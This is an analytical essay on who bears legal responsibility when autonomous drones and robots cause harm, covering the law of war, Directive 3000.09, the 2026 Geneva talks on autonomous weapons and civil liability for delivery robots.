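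Soldiers who want to surrender to a robot also can't tell whether a person is watching. One partial solution is for a robot with a machine gun to hold fire against people whenever it loses the link to its operator. Russian troops could then jam a robot guarding a road and walk past it, so a commander who relies on the robot would be tempted to let its software keep shooting without an operator. Anyone who came forward with a cardboard sign would then depend on the software to recognise it as a surrender.

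## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

If a robot under software control shoots a soldier who is trying to surrender, no person chose to shoot him, but people chose to send the robot and decided what it would do without a communications link. The law of war places duties on those people and on the state they serve, and it applies to a $500 drone as it does to a bomber.

Suppose a drone operator marks an army truck at the edge of a village from a kilometre away. The control link fails and the drone's final-approach guidance takes over. The truck drives behind a barn, a baker's van comes out on the other side, and the drone follows the van and kills the baker. Whether anyone broke the law depends mainly on what the crew and its commander knew beforehand and what else they could have done.

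### Five duties and a baker's van

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Ukraine and Russia are both parties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules.

The rule of distinction allows an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects. The operator followed it by marking the truck, and an honest mistake about a target is not in itself a war crime. The rule also forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The law sets no maximum error rate for this test, but a drone that switches to the wrong vehicle once in a thousand attacks would probably pass, while one that does so every third time would probably fail, at least near civilian traffic.

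Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect, not how the attack turned out. If tests had shown a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, the attack on the truck might well have been lawful. But an army that made 10,000 such attacks should expect to hit the wrong vehicle about 200 times. Lawyers usually assess proportionality one attack at a time, so every attack could be lawful even if the total harm was large.

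Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if they find that the target isn't military. Nobody can cancel this attack after the link fails. That doesn't make the drone illegal, but the crew has to take its precautions earlier. The crew could have waited until the truck left the village, used a fibre-optic drone, or set the software to abort if it lost sight of the truck.

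Cheap drones make some precautions easier to demand, because a crew that would lose only a $500 drone by aborting a strike can't easily argue that aborting was too expensive. An army could reply that letting the target truck escape matters more than losing the drone. That argument is stronger if the truck is carrying missiles than if it is carrying tents.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't apply in the van case because software can't commit a crime and the operator made an honest mistake. The commander could still be directly responsible for ordering the attack, for example after reading reports that the software confused vehicles near busy roads.

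Finally, article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons and determine whether the law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of this drone should have asked what it does when it loses both its link and its target. A guidance module changes how a drone behaves, so a state should review the module even if its army has flown the same airframe for years.

### From the operator to the state

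| Who | What could make them responsible for the van | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Marking the truck without a proper check, or ignoring an order not to attack near traffic | Discipline or prosecution |
| Commander | Ordering the attack despite a known fault, or skipping feasible precautions | Discipline or prosecution |
| Software supplier | Hiding a known fault or failing to fix it | A lost contract, perhaps a lawsuit |
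| State | A breach of the law of war by its forces | A duty to compensate the victims |

Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone of a war crime over the van. The International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also convicted people who had attacked civilians recklessly. A commander who ignored a high error rate could therefore be guilty by the tribunal's standard but not by the International Criminal Court's. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Russia and the United States are not members, though the court can still prosecute Russians for crimes in Ukraine.

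Suppliers are even harder to hold responsible. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to make Aegis, but a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

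The US government now wants suppliers to have less say over how it uses their software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it.

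A supplier that can't restrict how an army uses its software has a stronger case that the state should answer for that use. But the supplier often knows best how the software fails. If its engineers knew that a drone's software confused trucks with vans and told nobody, the commander had no chance to guard against that mistake, and it would be wrong to put all the blame on the army.

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so it can't escape a claim by blaming a program. In Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone apparently chose its own target, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Their relatives can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, without identifying the person who sent the drone. However, the register only records claims, and it covers only damage by Russia, so it would not help a Russian victim's family.

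### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, introduced the term in its title. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame them for what they can't predict. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the particular target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

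The usual reply is that a commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt made this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), and the Pentagon takes a similar view. An official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully.

This reply works well if the commander knew how the drone might fail. A commander who reads that a drone picks the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of attacks, and then sends it into traffic, has accepted that risk even without predicting which vehicle it would hit. A gunner likewise accepts that some shells land off target.

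The reply is weaker if the fault came from a recent update that nobody told the unit about, because the commander then had no reason to expect it. Often someone else did have reason to, such as an official who approved the update without testing it, and an investigation could find that person if the army kept good records. Sometimes everyone took reasonable care and the software still failed. Nobody deserves punishment for that, just as nobody does when a shell with a hidden defect falls short. Autonomy could make such cases more common, especially when software changes often.

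Investigators may also blame someone who had little control. Longo warns that without clear rules on who answers for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". This could easily happen to an operator who has six seconds to check each strike request. Investigators can easily identify who pressed "approve", but the commander who gave that person 100 drones had more influence over the mistake.

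*War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes making states liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. If a state paid $100,000 in compensation for each of the 200 vehicles attacked by mistake in the earlier example, it would owe $20 million. Averaged over all the attacks, that is $2,000 per attack, four times the price of the drone. The state would have a good financial reason to improve the software, as long as a court or commission could make it pay.

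### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which binds only the American military, is due for revision. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

The directive sets requirements for design and testing and sends some weapons to senior officials for approval. It doesn't ban certain weapons, according to Lawfare, though many people believe it does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's full text, excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, and unarmed machines. An FPV drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable until it hits the target probably counts as a hand-guided munition. The cheapest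 and most common kind of attack drone in Ukraine might therefore be outside the directive if Americans used it, though the law of war would still apply.

Adding final-approach guidance would bring the same drone under the directive. It would be "semi-autonomous", because an operator still selects the target. The directive requires such a weapon to keep its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator. A drone that lost track of the truck behind the barn couldn't get input, so on a natural reading it should have aborted.

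Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval unless they also have an autonomous mode. Suppose a drone normally attacks only what its pilot marks, but can find another target by itself if jamming cuts the link. It needs senior approval even if the pilot almost never uses that mode.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense before formal development, and again before the military fields it. Some defensive weapons are exempt. One exemption covers weapons that choose which incoming objects to shoot down to protect a staffed base, as long as an operator supervises them. An interceptor drone that protected such a base from Shahed drones could qualify.

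The first version of the directive, from 2012, already addressed cases like the baker's van. It defined an "unintended engagement" as the use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it listed jamming, deception and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

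Few outsiders can judge how well the senior review works. Lawfare, citing the Congressional Research Service, wrote that no weapon was known to have gone through the review by 2019 and that there was no sign of a change since. Congress has asked for more information. The 2026 defence act covers notification of waivers of the directive and adds provisions on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

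CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the next version should also cover software that selects targets and assigns them to weapons. Suppose a program picks 100 targets and sends one simple drone to each. An official who examined only one drone would see a machine that flies to coordinates and would miss the software that chose every target. CSIS is right that reviewers need to look at the whole system. But it proposes covering any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include route planners and programs that sort reports, leaving reviewers less time for the software that chooses targets.

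### Four hundred drones and a new version every month

The Pentagon's two-stage approval suits weapons that take years to develop and then change little, but cheap drones change far more often. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone. If each type's software changed every four weeks, reviewers would have to consider 5,200 versions a year.

Most of these changes would be minor. At two working days per version, the reviews would take about 10,400 days a year, or 47 people working full time. An army that flies millions of drones could staff that. Senior officials' time would be a tighter limit. The directive requires new approval if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If one version in 50 met that test, officials would face 104 cases a year and would have to approve each twice, which is four approvals a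 week on top of their other work.

An army could approve limits for a family of drones instead of approving each version separately. For example, it might allow any version that attacks only armoured vehicles, aborts when it loses its target and passes a fixed set of tests. The directive's wording could allow this, because a change needs new senior approval only if it falls outside what officials have already approved. Engineers would still have to test every version, because retraining an object detector to recognise a new tank may make it worse at recognising ambulances, even though the drone's description hasn't changed.

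Cheap drones are easier to test in large numbers. To be 95 percent confident that a drone picks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1 percent of attacks, testers need about 300 trials without an error. Even if every trial destroyed a $500 drone, the drones would cost $150,000 in total. The same test with an American Launched Effects drone, at $501,000 each, would cost about $150 million. Most trials could use recorded video or drones without explosives. It is harder to make the tests resemble a front where the enemy changes its camouflage and jamming every few weeks.

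The need for such reviews will grow if the United States buys as many drones as it plans to. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. Its planners have until the end of December to discuss new purchasing powers with Congress. If those powers speed up buying and no more people are added to test software, reviewers will have less time for each version.

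Ukraine and Russia both have a duty to review new weapons, but neither publishes much about how it does so. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human decides on each strike, and former Ukrainian drone operators say their unit or a higher command usually decided on strikes near civilians. Those practices are useful precautions. The reported test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, is much harder to reconcile with the law, which protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

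CSIS says Russia has come closest to full autonomy, with its V2U drone, and is free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries have. Russian policy may lack those limits, but Russia has the same treaty duties as Ukraine. CSIS is also inconsistent about what Russia has achieved. It says nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The evidence from Zaporizhzhia supports the narrower claim that some Russian drones can choose their final target.

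### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

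Most of them had wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding treaty within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that this group asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, though that vote doesn't commit them to anything.

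The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one opponent can block a majority. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported in September that the United States and Russia were resisting. Accounts of the final night differ in emphasis. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to both countries, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, focuses on Russia. The Science Diplomat says the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough.

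China has spoken in favour of a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five features of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn and expand their abilities on their own. A $500 drone that chooses which truck to attack but runs out of battery in ten minutes would hardly fit this definition. A state could therefore support China's ban and keep almost every cheap autonomous drone in use today.

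*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the agreement as minimal, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) is more hopeful. Both descriptions are fair. Governments have agreed to draft a text after 13 years of discussion, but the consensus rule that prevented a treaty mandate also applies to the drafting. The convention's parties last adopted restrictions on a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. They added a protocol in 2003, but it mostly concerns clearing up unexploded munitions.

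### What the draft says, and what it would reach

The experts already have a working draft, which they call the rolling text. Before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that this draft could form the basis of an agreement between states. The May 2025 version describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on the types of target and on how long, over what area and at what scale a weapon operates.

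Governments can still change this wording, and the difference between "judgement" and "control" matters. The American directive requires only human judgment. Someone can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon and the area, but control suggests an ability to affect what happens afterwards. In the attack on the truck, the commander exercised judgment, but nobody had control during the last 36 seconds. "Context-appropriate" could allow such an attack if the drone aborted when it lost its target. A government could also use the phrase to argue that no control is appropriate on a jammed battlefield because none is possible.

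The directive and the draft would treat common low-cost systems roughly as follows:

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Outside, because it is unarmed | Outside |
| FPV drone that a pilot steers to the end | Probably outside | Outside |
| Drone that follows a marked truck after losing its link | Covered, no senior review | Probably outside, because a person selected the truck |
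| Drone that searches an area and picks a target | Covered, with senior review | Covered |
| Interceptor that picks incoming drones near a staffed base | Covered, no senior review if an operator supervises it | Probably covered, unless states exempt weapons that attack only objects |
| Separate software that proposes targets for approval | Probably outside | Outside |

The main weakness is in the last row, because rules that apply only when no human intervenes are easy to avoid by adding an approval button. An operator who gets six seconds to approve each target counts as intervening, while a commander who studies a field all morning and then sends a drone to search it for ten minutes does not. The rules would be stricter on the commander, whose decision may involve much more human thought. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring that anyone who approves a target have enough time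 and information to refuse.

Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should write rules for specific types of system instead of for military "AI" in general. A rule on drones that lose their communications link could require them to abort when they lose sight of a marked target. A rule on area searches could set a maximum duration. Such rules are easier to test than a requirement for "context-appropriate" control, but diplomats would have to revise them as designs changed, which is slow when decisions require consensus.

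Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it. It would do little about criminal groups, and police robots would mostly fall under national law. States that refused to join would still have to follow the existing law of war, whose rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already protect civilians.

### When a delivery robot injures someone

Civil law mostly determines who should pay. In the United States, a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot must generally show that the company was careless or that the robot was defective. The woman in Arizona who is suing Starship doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hurt her. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so the company would be liable if a remote supervisor drove the robot into the pedestrian. If the software did, the company or the manufacturer might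 be liable.

A victim needs evidence, and the company holds most of it. The European Union has tried to make claims easier with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively hard to prove one. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault it introduces in a later update.

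The bus crash in Tallinn happened too early for these rules to apply, but it shows why they could help. It is still unclear whether a person or the software moved the robot after the crash, but the answer matters little to an injured passenger if the same company runs the robots, writes their software and employs their supervisors.

Victims also need a company that can pay. Pennsylvania requires businesses that run delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. If a robot injured nine people, the minimum coverage would come to about $11,000 each. The company could owe more than its insurance covers, but a small company might have little else to pay with.

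The baker's family would usually have no company to sue and no court that could order the army to show its records. If the army wanted to investigate, it would need the picture in which the operator marked the truck, the time the link failed and the software version on the drone. The ground station would have received nothing after the link failed, and the impact would probably destroy the drone's own recording, so the last images of the van might be lost unless another drone had filmed it.
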